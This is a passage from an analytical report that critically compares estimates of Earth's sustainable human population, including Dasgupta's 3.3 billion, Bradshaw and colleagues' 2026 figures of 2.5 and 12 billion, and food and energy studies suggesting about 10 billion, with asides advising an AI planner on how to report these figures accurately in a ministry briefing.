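| 6 TW, two-thirds of the limit | 2 billion | 0.8 billion |
| 9 TW, no safety margin | 3 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 30 TW, Holdren's scenario | 10 billion | 4 billion |

Removing the safety margin adds a billion people to Daily and colleagues' preferred figure, and using Holdren's ceiling adds eight billion. Daily and colleagues doubted that the world could use 30 terawatts even temporarily without devastating ecological consequences, and Holdren was unsure too. But their own limit of 9 terawatts is a judgement that the safe level was about 30% below what people were then using, and wasn't derived from measurements of soil, species or climate. They suggested that people might find the real limit by reducing the scale of human activity until ecosystems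 stopped declining.

They were also open about the values involved, which they called "personal preferences". They wanted a population small enough for everyone to have a decent life even if wealth remained unequal, for other species to survive, and for some wilderness to be left for "hikers and hermits". They also wanted it large enough to keep many cultures alive and fill lively cities. Many people share these preferences, but they don't determine whether to choose 6 terawatts or 9, because someone who loves wilderness just as much might accept more risk.

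They end their essay by asking what would follow if the best number were really 4 billion. They answer that the policy implications would be the same, since 5.5 billion people were alive and the total was rising fast. That reasoning helps decide whether growth should slow, but it isn't enough for a plan that needs a specific number, because a limit of 4 billion allows twice as many people as a limit of 2 billion.

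Low-carbon energy is a larger problem for the calculation, because it means damage no longer rises in step with energy use. If each terawatt did half as much harm, the same reasoning would give a ceiling of 18 terawatts instead of 9, and 4 billion people instead of 2 billion with the same safety margin. For 30 terawatts to do no more harm than 9 did in the early 1990s, the damage per terawatt would have to fall by 70%, or by 80% to keep the 50% margin. Compared with coal, wind, solar and nuclear electricity already cut carbon dioxide emissions by much more than that.

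The footprint accounts once contained a similar mistake. Early editions counted nuclear electricity as though it came from coal, to keep the footprint out of arguments about nuclear power. The accounts dropped this method in 2008, and Lin and colleagues now call it "scientifically flawed". The 1994 calculation in effect does the same for every energy source, although Daily and colleagues said that more benign technologies might limit damage.

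Clean energy doesn't prevent all environmental damage, however. An electric chainsaw fells trees as well as a petrol one, and *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals* lists chainsaws, bulldozers and modern trawlers among the inventions that made it cheaper to deplete nature. But cheap power could also reduce damage, for example by running desalination plants so that less water is drawn from aquifers. Total energy use is therefore a worse guide to damage than it was in 1994, and a planner that reuses the 2 billion figure should say that the figure assumes roughly the energy sources of 1994.

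### Dasgupta's 3.3 billion

Dasgupta combines the footprint with a model of the world economy, in an annex to a review of the economics of biodiversity for the British Treasury. Dasgupta (2024), in *How Many People Can Earth Support in Comfort?*, starts from what he calls the Impact Inequality:

Ny/α > G(S)

Here N is the number of people, y is output per person, and α is the efficiency with which the economy turns nature's goods into output. S is the stock of nature, and G(S) is the amount that stock renews in a year. The left side is what people demand from nature, and the right side is what nature can keep supplying. People can close the gap by being fewer, poorer or more efficient, or by restoring nature so that it renews more.

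Nobody has measured G(S) for the whole planet, so Dasgupta takes the size of the gap from the footprint accounts and rounds it down to 1.5 to be cautious. The next step is a standard economic formula for total output, Q:

Q = √K × √(workers)

K combines natural capital and produced capital. The square roots mean that 1% more workers add only about half a percent to output, because each has less land and machinery to work with. The calculation then has three steps:

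1. In 2019, about 3 billion workers produced about $120 trillion, so √K was about 2.2 billion.
2. A sustainable K is the 2019 figure divided by 1.5, so its square root is about 1.8 billion.
3. One person in 2.6 is a worker. Setting output per person at y and solving for the population gives N = (1.8 billion ÷ y)² ÷ 2.6.

Dasgupta sets y at $20,000 in 2011 prices, which is typical of upper-middle-income countries and a quarter above the 2019 world average of about $16,000. His published estimate is about 3.3 billion people, while the rounded inputs above give 3.1 billion. Using an overshoot of 1.7 instead of 1.5 would lower the 3.1 billion to 2.7 billion.

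The choice of living standard matters much more, because the formula squares it. In this model, halving the population leaves each remaining worker with more land and machinery, but there are fewer workers, so income per person rises by only about 41%. Doubling it would require the population to fall by three-quarters.

An earlier calculation by Partha and Aisha Dasgupta was simpler. According to Cafaro's *What is the optimal human population?*, they divided a world output of $110 trillion by an overshoot of 1.6 and got a sustainable output of roughly $70 trillion a year. At $20,000 each, that supports 3.5 billion people. The calculation keeps the $70 trillion fixed however many workers there are, so halving income per person doubles the population it supports.

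A third approach uses data that *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals* presents for another purpose. Across 136 countries, doubling income raises the average footprint by only about a third. Dividing the world's 12.2 billion global hectares by the footprint expected at each income gives the last column below.

| Income per person | Annex model | Fixed world output | Footprint by income |
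|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 12.5 billion | 7 billion | 4.8 billion |
| $20,000 | 3.1 billion | 3.5 billion | 3.6 billion |
| $40,000 | 0.8 billion | 1.75 billion | 2.7 billion |

The columns use slightly different price years, but this matters far less than the choice of model. The three methods nearly agree at an income of $20,000. This agreement is less significant because all three start from recent data on a world where the average income was not far below $20,000, and their answers diverge as income moves away from that level. The highest answer is more than twice the lowest at $10,000 and more than three times the lowest at $40,000.

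The annex says that trying other living standards would be simple, but adds, "We resist doing that." The $10,000 row shows why this was wise. A population of 12.5 billion at $10,000 each would produce $125 trillion a year, more than the $120 trillion that the same calculation treats as unsustainable in 2019. This result is possible because the model ties demand on nature to K, so extra workers add output without taking more from forests or rivers.

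One of Dasgupta's published results has the same weakness. The annex also estimates that 9 billion people could sustainably earn about $11,840 each, or $107 trillion in total, per year. At that income, if efficiency stayed at its 2019 level, as the journal version of the model assumes, demand under the Impact Inequality would be about a third higher than what nature can supply.

The annex also disputes that overconsumption in rich countries explains the whole problem. If the 1.5 billion people in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, halved their average income from $40,000 to $20,000, overshoot would fall from 1.6 to 1.2 Earths, which is still too high. This assumes that a person's footprint halves when their income does. The 136-country data suggest that the footprint would fall by only about a quarter, so overshoot would probably remain above 1.2 Earths. The same data imply that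 moving income from rich people to poor people, with the total unchanged, would slightly increase the world's footprint. That is hard to reconcile with the annex's claim that inequality would make the sustainable population smaller than 3.3 billion.

Constant efficiency is probably the most doubtful assumption for a plan that runs to 2176. *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals* estimates that efficiency rose by about 3.5% a year between 1992 and 2014, fast enough to double in twenty years, but world output grew almost as fast and used up the gain. Closing the gap by 2030 would have required efficiency to rise by 10% a year, which the paper reasonably treats as out of reach. That figure is high largely because the deadline is short. If people had fifty years to close the gap and stopped the decline of nature, efficiency would need to rise by about 4.5% a year.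 The dispute over decoupling, meaning growth in income with little or no growth in environmental damage, is about whether efficiency can outpace growth for that long.

Dasgupta's annex says it is probably better to read 3.3 billion as a sign of how quickly people have overstrained nature than as a target. Dasgupta and colleagues call their estimates crude and say the data are too sparse for error bars. They also expect technology to keep wasting nature as long as nature is free or subsidised, and they put the subsidies at $4–6 trillion a year. If people paid something like nature's true worth, inventors would have a reason to economise on it, and future generations might live better than the average person does today. The 3.3 billion figure therefore depends on present prices as well as present technology.

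Other footprint-based estimates vary in the same way. Cafaro reports that the Dasguptas' earlier calculation gives 1.8 billion when revised to measure a person's impact by production instead of consumption. Goff describes a 2016 estimate of 3.1 billion by Lianos and Pseiridis, which allows for no further technical improvement.

The estimates of 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5 billion all rely on the same accounts for their measure of overshoot, so an AI planner that finds them in the literature should not report them as three studies that independently agree. Carbon dioxide is the largest item in those accounts, and a large fall in emissions would raise all three estimates together. Bradshaw and colleagues' 2026 estimate is a more independent check because it relies on population records.

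## The 2026 dispute over reading the limit from population records

Ecologists can often tell that a deer herd is running short of something without measuring its food. They count the deer each year and see whether growth slows as the herd gets larger. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues applied this reasoning to two centuries of world population figures in *Global human population has surpassed Earth's sustainable carrying capacity*, published in *Environmental Research Letters* in March 2026.

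The paper gives a maximum of about 12 billion people and a sustainable population of about 2.5 billion. Only the 12 billion figure comes from the slowdown in growth, and it is well above the 8.3 billion people now alive, so the slowdown by itself doesn't show that humanity has passed any limit. The paper's title depends on the 2.5 billion figure, which comes from a different calculation.

### From slowing growth to 12 billion

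For each year from 1800 to 2023, Bradshaw and colleagues calculated the growth rate, r:

r = ln(next year's population ÷ this year's population)

If the population rises from 8.00 to 8.07 billion, r is about 0.0087, or 0.87% a year. They then plotted r against the population in the same year, N, and fitted straight lines to the points. Ecologists call this the Ricker model:

r = a + bN

If b is negative, growth slows as the population rises, and it stops when N = −a ÷ b, which corresponds to K in the logistic equation.

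The records fall into three periods. R² is the share of the variation in growth rates that the line accounts for.

| Period | Growth rate as the population rose | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1949 | Increased | 0.49 |
| 1950–1961 | No clear pattern | – |
| 1962–2023 | Decreased | 0.95 |

The line for 1962–2023 starts at about 0.0288 and drops by about 0.0024 for every extra billion people, so it reaches zero at 12 billion (0.0288 ÷ 0.0024). Statistical error in the fit gives a range of 11.7 to 12.4 billion, and Bradshaw and colleagues expect the population to reach that level between 2067 and 2076.

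Those dates do not follow from the line. Growth slows as the population approaches 12 billion, so the last part of the rise takes a very long time. Starting from 8.1 billion in 2023, the line gives about 10.7 billion in 2070 and 11.4 billion in 2100. To reach 12 billion by 2070, the population would have to grow by an average of about 0.8% a year, which is close to the present rate. The dates may come from extending the fall in r over time instead of running the model forward.

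The paper compares its maximum and the dates for it with other projections, and concludes that the higher ones, such as the UN's high scenario, look more plausible. But the line's figure for 2070 is less than half a billion above the 10.3 billion peak in the UN's central projection.

The paper also describes the 12 billion inconsistently. The methods section distinguishes it from the number Earth could physically sustain, because people would reach it only by running down natural resources. A figure caption calls it the "maximum (biophysical) global population size". The description in the methods is better because the calculation is a population projection, which estimates where numbers would level off if growth kept slowing as it has since 1962.

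### Haubrock's criticisms and the reply

P. J. Haubrock published a comment on the paper in the same journal. In July, Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) listed seven criticisms and answered each in *Reply to comment on 'Global human population has surpassed Earth's sustainable carrying capacity'*.

| Haubrock's criticism, as the reply lists it | The authors' answer |
|---|---|
| Falling birth rates can explain the slowdown without any ecological limit | Social and ecological causes can work together |
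| A logistic model doesn't suit a society that keeps changing | The model only summarises the net effect, and the future may depart from it |
| World population is a poor stand-in for crowding | Many countries lack reliable local counts, and trade spreads shortages |
| Population and environmental damage may correlate only because both have risen | Agreed, but the correlations are supporting evidence and not proof of cause |
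| "Sustainable carrying capacity" includes value judgements | Agreed |
| The paper favours population over institutions and technology | Other research neglects population |
| The title overstates the evidence | The title refers to a sustainable number, not a fixed physical ceiling |

The slowdown itself is real. Bradshaw and colleagues randomly altered the population figures 10,000 times to allow for counting errors, and growth still fell as the population rose after 1962. They also found a slowdown in all seven world regions. Adding up the regional maximums gives a wider range, 10.9 to 14.9 billion, partly because growth in sub-Saharan Africa began to slow only in about 2010.

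An R² of 0.95 is still weak evidence that the rising population caused its growth rate to fall. World population has grown by roughly 80 million a year since 1962, so a graph of growth rate against population looks much like a graph of growth rate against the date. Almost anything that rose steadily over those sixty years, such as girls' schooling, could fit about as well. The researchers reply that growth rates are less prone to such false matches than quantities that keep rising. That is often true, but this growth rate has been falling for sixty years.

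The line for 1800–1949 shows how badly such a fit can fail outside the years it covers. An analyst who extended it forward in 1949 would have predicted an infinite population by about 2050, because growth would keep speeding up as numbers rose. Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge that logistic models "cannot necessarily predict the future". They warn of departures caused by climate change or environmental collapse, but birth rates could also fall faster than the line implies.

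### Falling birth rates as the rival explanation

Demographers usually explain the rise and fall in growth by the demographic transition, the move from high birth and death rates to low ones. Delventhal, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2020), in *Demographic Transitions Across Time and Space*, assembled records for 186 countries over more than 250 years and found that almost every country has gone through this change or is going through it now. In the classic case, death rates fall first. An invented country shows what happens to growth:

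| Stage | Births per 1,000 people a year | Deaths per 1,000 people a year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transition | 40 | 38 | 0.2% |
| After death rates fall | 40 | 15 | 2.5% |
| After birth rates fall too | 17 | 8 | 0.9% |

The population grows throughout, at first faster and faster and then more slowly, although nothing has run short. The world as a whole followed roughly this path.

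Several of the paper's findings fit this explanation better than a shortage of resources. Life expectancy rose during the slowdown, whereas a herd short of food usually loses more of its young and weak. Growth also began to slow in 1962, eight years before humanity's ecological footprint exceeded what the planet renews, so that overshoot can't have started the slowdown. Growth slowed earlier and faster in richer regions with lower birth rates than in poorer ones. It fell more steeply in China, where the government restricted births for decades, than in any of the seven regions.

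Bradshaw and colleagues reply that scarcity doesn't have to kill people to slow growth. Crowding and conflict can put people off having children, higher costs can make children less affordable, and pollution may harm fertility. Some of this is probably happening. For example, a couple who can't afford a second bedroom may well stop at one child. But if every reason for having fewer children counts as a response to population size, a fall in birth rates can't show whether soil or water is running out.

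They also object that demographic transition theory describes the fall in birth rates without explaining it, and that it generalises from Western Europe. Their main example is the Indian state of Kerala, where fertility had fallen to about 1.8 births per woman by 1991 despite modest incomes. Saudi Arabia, which was much richer, averaged about 5.8 between 1980 and 2000. This is good evidence that income alone does not determine family size. But they attribute Kerala's decline to education, public health services and the empowerment of women, which are social causes of the kind Haubrock had in mind.

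The reply also narrows the paper's claim. It says the paper's inference is not "r declines therefore carrying capacity is exceeded", and that the main result is the abrupt change in the relationship between growth and population. That result is sound, and the title of an early version, Bradshaw's *Global human population ended self-facilitation in the 1950s* (2024), describes it more accurately than the published title does. "Self-facilitation" means that a larger population grows faster, as happened until 1949. To defend the published title, the reply adds evidence from the ecological footprint, so the claim that humanity has passed a limit depends on that older measure, not on the new analysis of growth.

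The reply cites stronger evidence for the influence of population than the paper's correlations. Many studies that separate the effect of population from those of wealth and technology find that 1% more people goes with nearly 1% more carbon dioxide emissions. This supports the view that population size matters for environmental damage, but it doesn't show what size is sustainable.

### Where the 2.5 billion comes from

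In their abstract, Bradshaw and colleagues attribute the 2.5 billion figure to the Ricker model fitted to data from 1800–1949. The fitted line slopes upwards, so growth does not stop at any high population. The line reaches zero growth at a population close to zero.

Their methods describe a different calculation. They take the sustainable population to be the number of people alive when growth was fastest before 1950. They date that peak to 1929–30, when growth reached 1.1% a year, and give the population then as 2.47 billion. But only about 2 billion people were alive in 1930. The world population reached 2.5 billion in 1950, according to Prickly Paradigm Press' *The Technosphere and Human Population in the Anthropocene*.

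| Possible calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| People alive in 1929–30, as the methods describe | About 2 billion |
| Population at which the fitted 1800–1949 line reaches 1.1% growth | About 2.7 billion |
| People alive at the end of the period, in 1949 | About 2.5 billion |

Only the last row matches the published figure. The paper may have mistakenly used the period's largest population instead of the population in the year of fastest growth. Its code and data are public, so other researchers can check.

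Even with the right year, it isn't clear why the fastest growth should mark a sustainable population. A growth rate depends on births and deaths, and can be high while people cut down forests or drain aquifers. The paper's reason for choosing this point is that growth later switched from rising with population to falling with it, but that switch came about thirty years after 1930.

The result also depends on ending the search in 1949. Growth was much faster after the Second World War and peaked in 1962–63, when a little over 3 billion people were alive, so applying the same rule to the whole record would give about 3 billion. The earlier peak probably fell in 1929–30 partly because the next two decades brought disasters that the paper itself lists, including a Soviet famine that killed 8.7 million people and a world war that killed 50 million. Without them, growth might have peaked later,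 which would have raised the estimate even though the planet was no more productive.

### The supporting footprint sum

Bradshaw and colleagues support the 2.5 billion estimate with the footprint division described earlier. If 8 billion people use 1.7 Earths, a target of 0.5 Earths gives 2.35 billion, which is close to 2.47 billion. But a target of 0.7 Earths gives 3.3 billion, and a target of one Earth gives 4.7 billion. In their reply, they call the choice among targets below one Earth "inconsequential", because each shows that the population is too large for present consumption. Present use of 1.7 Earths already shows that demand is too high by this measure. But the choice matters for estimating the sustainable population, because doubling the target doubles the estimate.

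They also describe 2.47 billion as "remarkably close" to Dasgupta's 3.3 billion, which is a third higher. In the reply, they say that the demographic, economic and footprint estimates converge. But the economic and footprint estimates rely on the same accounts, and the research teams overlap. The paper's eight authors include Wackernagel, Aisha Dasgupta and Paul Ehrlich, who all worked on the footprint or on earlier low estimates.

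### The assumptions the paper set out to avoid

Bradshaw and colleagues wrote that earlier estimates varied so widely mainly because of different assumptions, which they called "a problem we avoided" by using population data alone. In their reply to Haubrock, they agreed that sustainable carrying capacity "cannot be value-free" and that it depends on acceptable consumption, equity and environmental risk.

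That agreement undermines the original claim. Population records contain no information about how well people should live or how much wild nature they should keep. A calculation from those records alone can omit such questions, but the authors implicitly answer them when they call its result "sustainable". Most of Cohen's eleven questions therefore apply to the 2.5 billion estimate as much as to the estimates it was meant to improve on.

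The reply also says that the paper doesn't promote a normative position. Yet the paper describes a world at its sustainable population as "better" than one at the maximum, with more stable economies, less environmental damage and more cultures preserved. Many readers would share that preference, but it can't be tested with the growth rates.

### How the figure spread

The public accounts of the study added a claim about living standards to the estimate of 2.5 billion. In Flinders University's press release *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point*, Bradshaw said that about 2.5 billion people could live comfortably and with economic security within ecological limits. But the demographic calculation used no data on income, housing or diet, and most people alive in 1930 or 1950 were poor by today's standards.

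In the ScienceAlert news article *Earth's Population Has Surpassed The Planet's Capacity, Study Suggests*, Cockerill (2026) called 2.5 billion the optimum population at current levels of resource consumption. That condition fits the footprint sum, which assumes today's average standard of living, better than it fits the growth records. Cockerill also presented 12 billion as the "absolute maximum" carrying capacity, and cautioned near the end that the numbers are estimates, valid only within the limits of the data.

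The campaign group Negative Population Growth then repeated ScienceAlert's version in *Earth's Limits Are No Longer Theoretical, Study Warns*. On 14 July, six days after the authors' reply appeared, the Ukrainian broadcaster 2+2 gave the sustainable population as 2.5 billion in *Населення Землі досягло 8,3 мільярда* (2026). The broadcaster cited another news outlet, which had cited a third.

Population Matters, which campaigns for a smaller population, supported parts of the research, as did The Kids Research Institute Australia. Both the paper and the university's press release disclose this. The support doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, and the mismatch between 1930 and 2.47 billion would be just as serious with any other funder. But an AI planner that includes the figure in a briefing should tell the ministry about the support. The planner should also count all these articles as one estimate,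 however many a search returns.

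## The case that ten billion people could live well with different farming, diets and energy

Many researchers who study food and energy accept that humanity is damaging the climate, rivers and wildlife, but they disagree that the damage reveals a limit on population. They think what people eat, how they farm and where their energy comes from matter more than how many people there are, so the same planet can sustain very different numbers. The best-known example is *Feeding ten billion people is possible within four terrestrial planetary boundaries* (Gerten, Heck and colleagues, 2020), which found that Earth could sustainably feed 3.4 billion people with the farming and diets of 2005, and 10.2 billion if both changed.

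### Planetary boundaries

"Sustainably" here means within planetary boundaries, which are proposed limits on environmental change beyond which the risk of serious and lasting damage rises. Scientists first proposed them in 2009. They used the Holocene, the roughly 12,000 years since the last ice age, as their reference because no other climate is known to have supported billions of people.

The Planetary Health Check (2026), a yearly assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, finds that humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, lists how serious each breach is.

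| Status in 2026 | Boundaries |
|---|---|
| Crossed, high risk | Climate change, damage to ecosystems, nitrogen and phosphorus flows, novel entities such as plastics and synthetic chemicals |
| Crossed, increasing risk | Land use (mainly loss of forest), fresh water, ocean acidification |
| Not crossed | Ozone layer, fine particles in the air |

Scientists counted three planetary boundaries as crossed in 2009, four in 2015 and six in 2023, according to the German broadcaster DW. Part of that rise comes from better measurement, since they had not yet set a limit for novel entities in 2009.

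Each of the nine limits caps the total pressure rather than the number of people, so the population that fits within it depends on how much pressure each person causes, as in Daily and colleagues' energy calculation. The optimists claim that people can greatly reduce the pressure per person.

### Feeding people within four boundaries

Gerten and colleagues used a computer model that simulates crops, forests, water and carbon across the world's land, in cells about 55 kilometres wide at the equator. They applied the four boundaries that farming affects most directly on land: ecosystems, land use, fresh water and nitrogen.

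In their simulation, Gerten and colleagues first removed any farming that broke a boundary. Farmers gave up fields in protected areas and in places where more than 5% of species face extinction. Forests regrew where too little remained. People stopped taking water that rivers need to support wildlife, and farmers cut fertiliser wherever nitrogen in rivers exceeded 1 milligram per litre. The researchers then looked for ways to grow and save more food without crossing the boundaries again.

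Dividing the paper's calorie totals by its assumed intake of 2,355 kilocalories per person per day gives the number of people fed at each step. Each row includes all the changes above it.

| Step | People fed |
|---|---|
| Farming and diets of 2005, boundaries ignored | 6.7 billion |
| Give up farmland to protect species | 5.9 billion |
| Restore forests | 5.4 billion |
| Leave more water in rivers | 5.1 billion |
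| Cut fertiliser | **3.4 billion** |
| Move crops, irrigation and fertiliser to where the boundaries leave room | 5.4 billion |
| Use water and nutrients better | 7.8 billion |
| Halve food loss and waste | 8.9 billion |
| Eat less animal protein | **10.2 billion** |

Moving production would allow the world to support about 2 billion more people. Farmers would irrigate more land in sub-Saharan Africa, Argentina and the eastern United States, and abandon fields in parts of Asia. At this step, the world would have 16% less farmland and use 38% less nitrogen than in 2005.

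Better water and nitrogen management would add another 2.4 billion people. Farmers would store half the rain that now runs off their fields, prevent half the wasteful evaporation from soil, and install drip or sprinkler irrigation where the crop allows. At least 75% of the nitrogen they apply would end up in the harvest. Halving food waste would add 1.1 billion people, and limiting farmed animals to a quarter of the protein in each region's diet would add 1.3 billion.

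The 3.4 billion figure is close to Dasgupta's 3.3 billion, but it assumes a plain diet rather than an income of $20,000. It also doesn't rely on the ecological footprint, so it is independent evidence that present farming can't last. But the exact number depends heavily on the nitrogen limit, which alone lowers it by 1.7 billion. The researchers set that limit at the strict end of a range from 1 to 3 milligrams per litre.

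The 10.2 billion figure also has weaknesses. Gerten and colleagues left out phosphorus, which they say might restrict food production about as much as nitrogen does. They assumed that people stop climate change mainly by giving up fossil fuels, and their main result doesn't account for damage to harvests from a warmer climate. The figure could also be too low, because they didn't count synthetic meat, desalination or the future inventions that some economists expect a larger population to produce. More intensive livestock farming would raise the total to 10.7 billion.

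The effect on food production also varies widely by region. Even with every change in place, the Middle East, the Indus basin, Indonesia and parts of Europe would grow less food than they do now. If the ministry's country is in one of these regions, feeding 10.2 billion people worldwide would require its farmers to produce less and its people to import more. An AI planner that applied the global percentage gain to that country would wrongly plan for a larger harvest.

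### The EAT-Lancet Commission's plan for 2050

The EAT-Lancet Commission (2025), an international group of researchers in health, farming and policy, tested a similar set of changes with several global models. Its recommended diet provides about 2,400 kilocalories a day, mostly from whole grains, vegetables, fruit, beans and nuts. It also allows some dairy and, each week, two eggs, two servings of fish, two of poultry and one of beef, pork or lamb.

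The Commission found that the world could supply this diet to 9.6 billion people in 2050 while reducing pressure on the environment, according to Climate-KIC's *A just food system within planetary boundaries*. This would require people to adopt the diet, farms to become more productive and efficient, and the world to halve food loss and waste.

Reducing pressure is a weaker result than staying within the boundaries. The Commission's summary gives these changes from 2020 to 2050:

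| | Present trends | The three changes | The three changes plus further mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | +4% | −7% | −14% |
| Farm emissions other than carbon dioxide | +33% | −20% | −34% |
| Irrigation water | +13% | +4% | +3% |
| Nitrogen and phosphorus use | +41% | +15% | −8% to −10% |

Nitrogen use rises by 15% under the three changes, whereas Gerten and colleagues needed a 38% cut just to get production back to enough food for 5.4 billion people. The Commission acknowledges that staying within the nutrient boundaries will take more effort. The two studies therefore support each other less than their similar totals suggest. The Commission's models also covered only five of the nine boundaries, as the Indian magazine Down To Earth reported.

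The water figure matters most for the ministry's reservoirs, but the text of the Commission's summary describes a 4% fall in demand while its chart shows a 4% rise. The rise is more likely to be right, because a later paper using many of the same models also implies a small increase.

The Commission provides good evidence that consumption matters as well as the number of people. The wealthiest 30% of countries cause more than 70% of food's contribution to exceeding the planetary boundaries, while 2.8 billion people cannot afford a healthy diet. But in the full report, *The EAT–Lancet Commission on healthy, sustainable, and just food systems*, Rockström, Thilsted and colleagues (2025) calculate that the diets of 6.9 billion people put too much pressure on the boundaries, so the problem isn't confined to the rich.

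### Energy for a decent life

People can have enough to eat and still live badly. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) therefore lists the goods and services a decent life requires and adds up the energy needed to provide them.

On their list, a family of four has a 60-square-metre home that needs very little heating or cooling, with a cooker, a fridge-freezer and a laptop. Everyone over ten has a phone. Each person gets 50 litres of clean water a day and 4 kilograms of new clothes a year. Each person also travels 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres a year, with limited use of cars and planes. Everyone has access to schools and hospitals.

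Providing all this with the best available technology takes 15.3 gigajoules of final energy per person a year. Final energy is what reaches users after losses in power stations and refineries. The roughly 9.7 billion people in the 2050 scenario would need 149 exajoules (149 billion gigajoules) a year, over 60% less than the world uses now.

That total equals a steady 4.7 terawatts, or nearly 7 with present-day losses added back. Daily and colleagues allotted a similar amount, 6 terawatts, to only 2 billion people. They allowed 3 kilowatts per person, while the 2020 list requires about half a kilowatt before losses.

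The low figure allows little for people's preferences. If households shrink to three people, homes get larger, and people fly more and eat more meat, the energy needed rises to about 24 gigajoules per person. Less advanced technology alone raises it to 26. Together, these changes raise it to about 40 and the world total to just under 400 exajoules, which is close to present use.

Hickel and Sullivan (2024), in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?*, reach a similar conclusion for materials as well as energy. They estimate that giving 8.5 billion people a decent standard of living would take about 30% of the energy and resources the world uses now. Roughly 80% of people currently fall short of that standard. At the same use per person, the UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion people would need about 36% of what the world uses now.

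They also calculate what would happen if 8.5 billion people used as much energy as the average person in an advanced economy. The total would be 3.1 times present use, which puts present use at about 420 exajoules. Dividing that amount by three levels of consumption shows how much the standard matters:

| Standard of living | Energy per person a year | People supplied by present energy use |
|---|---|---|
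| Decent living, best technology | 15.3 GJ | 27 billion |
| Decent living, higher demand and less advanced technology | 40 GJ | 10.5 billion |
| Average in advanced economies | 154 GJ | 2.7 billion |

None of these figures is a sustainable population, because most energy today comes from fossil fuels and the calculation ignores food, water and land. But the tenfold range comes entirely from differences in how people live and what technology they use.

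Inequality uses up much of the apparent surplus. *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed* (2025) compares national consumption with the needs of each country's poorest people. The world uses about 2.5 times the energy and materials needed for everyone to live decently. If inequality within countries stays as it is, current use is only about 1.5 times what is needed, because raising the poorest to a decent standard means raising everyone above them too. Hickel and Sullivan accept that their result depends on political change, and call for public provision of essential services, economic planning, and cuts to less necessary production in rich countries.

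### Whether a feasible change is a likely one

The studies above show what is possible with land and machines, but not what people will do. The best recent evidence on that difference comes from *Food systems transformation would reshape global agriculture* (Gibson, Sundiang and colleagues, 2026), which ran the Commission's three changes through ten economic models and compared the results with historical records.

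On present trends, production of meat from cattle, sheep and goats rises by 41% between 2020 and 2050. In the Commission's scenario it falls by about a third, and the world has more than 400 million fewer of these animals raised for meat. Total farmland shrinks by 6% while the population grows by 23%. The historical record shows two earlier falls in farmland of about 6%, one in the third century, during political crises in Rome and China, and one in the fourteenth, the century of the Great Famine and the Black Death.

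Some changes are less dramatic. The area planted with vegetables, fruit and nuts would grow about as fast as it has in recent decades. Gibson and colleagues suggest that new weight-loss drugs or shifts in social norms could change diets faster than past trends imply. But their models assume that people come to prefer the healthy diet at no cost, and the researchers say that sugar taxes, food labels and limits on advertising would not be enough on their own to change diets this much.

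Money is probably a smaller obstacle than politics. The Commission puts the cost at $200–500 billion a year, less than half a percent of the $120 trillion world output in Dasgupta's calculation. However, the yearly value of livestock production would drop by $630 billion from its 2020 level, and farmers facing that loss have more reason to organise than the many people whose health would improve a little. Wolfgang Lucht, who worked on the 2020 food study, said in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Feeding the world without wrecking the planet is possible* that the regions that have to change need to see clear benefits.

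The energy scenario is at least as demanding. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues assume that the world's entire housing stock is replaced by 2050 and that the countries using the most energy per person cut their use by about 95%. They note that no country yet achieves good outcomes on all social measures while staying within planetary boundaries. Supply looks more promising. According to the University of Leeds' *Decent living for all does not have to cost the Earth*, non-fossil sources already provided nearly half of the 149 exajoules the scenario needs when the paper appeared. Supplying 400 exajoules would take more than five times as much non-fossil energy as the world had then.

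### How much room for error remains

The food and energy studies each leave out land that the other's changes would require. Gerten and colleagues set aside no land for energy crops or for plantations to absorb carbon dioxide, and they warn that such plantations would probably reduce the number of people the land could feed. Homes built from timber instead of steel save energy but need forests. Some effects would help, such as the regrowth of forests in the 10.2 billion scenario, which would lower atmospheric carbon dioxide by about 35 parts per million.

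That scenario leaves almost no spare food. It could feed slightly fewer people than the UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion, and only if everyone ate exactly what they needed. If people ate 10% more on average, the same harvest would feed 9.3 billion. The boundaries are somewhat cautious, but the food supply has no reserve comparable to Daily and colleagues' safety margin for energy. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right that the population will peak at about 9 billion, the world could almost feed everyone within the four boundaries without the change in diet.

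Partial success is more likely than complete success or complete failure. If the world achieved half of each gain in farming, waste and diet, it could feed roughly 6 to 7 billion people within the four boundaries, fewer than are alive today. Farmers could feed the rest only by continuing to cross the boundaries.

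## The case that people raise the limit as their numbers grow

The food and energy studies treat better farming and cleaner power as changes that people might or might not adopt. Other thinkers argue that population growth itself causes these changes, so the limit rises as people approach it. In their view, a larger population makes resources scarcer, which gives people a reason to invent, and it also contains more inventors.

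Thomas Malthus was answering a version of this view when he warned in 1798 that population would outrun food. The New York Review of Books traces the view to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment thinker who expected new technology to support more people and education to lower birth rates.

The Danish economist Ester Boserup made this argument about farming in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965). Farmers with plenty of land can clear a patch of forest, crop it for two years and leave it for twenty to recover. This takes little work, but most of the land is always idle. As villages become crowded, farmers shorten the rest period and make up for it with weeding, ploughing, manure and irrigation. A field that produced 2 harvests in 22 years can then produce 22. Boserup thought farmers often knew these methods already and avoided the extra work until crowding made it worthwhile.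 If so, the amount of food a region grows today may reflect how few people live there, and is a poor guide to how many its land could feed.

Modern harvests fit this account fairly well. Average world crop yields have tripled in six decades, according to Our World in Data (2025), while the population grew somewhat less. But crowding only gives farmers a motive to raise yields. They also need credit, roads and peace, and many hungry regions have had growing populations for decades without a comparable rise in yields.

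### More people, more ideas

Later economists added a reason why a larger population might help even where nothing is scarce. If two people share a loaf, each gets half, but any number of people can use the same recipe. In 1990, Paul Romer based a theory of economic growth on this property of ideas. A new vaccine costs as much to invent for one billion people as for ten billion, so each person in a larger population can pay a smaller share. A larger population also has more people who might invent the vaccine.

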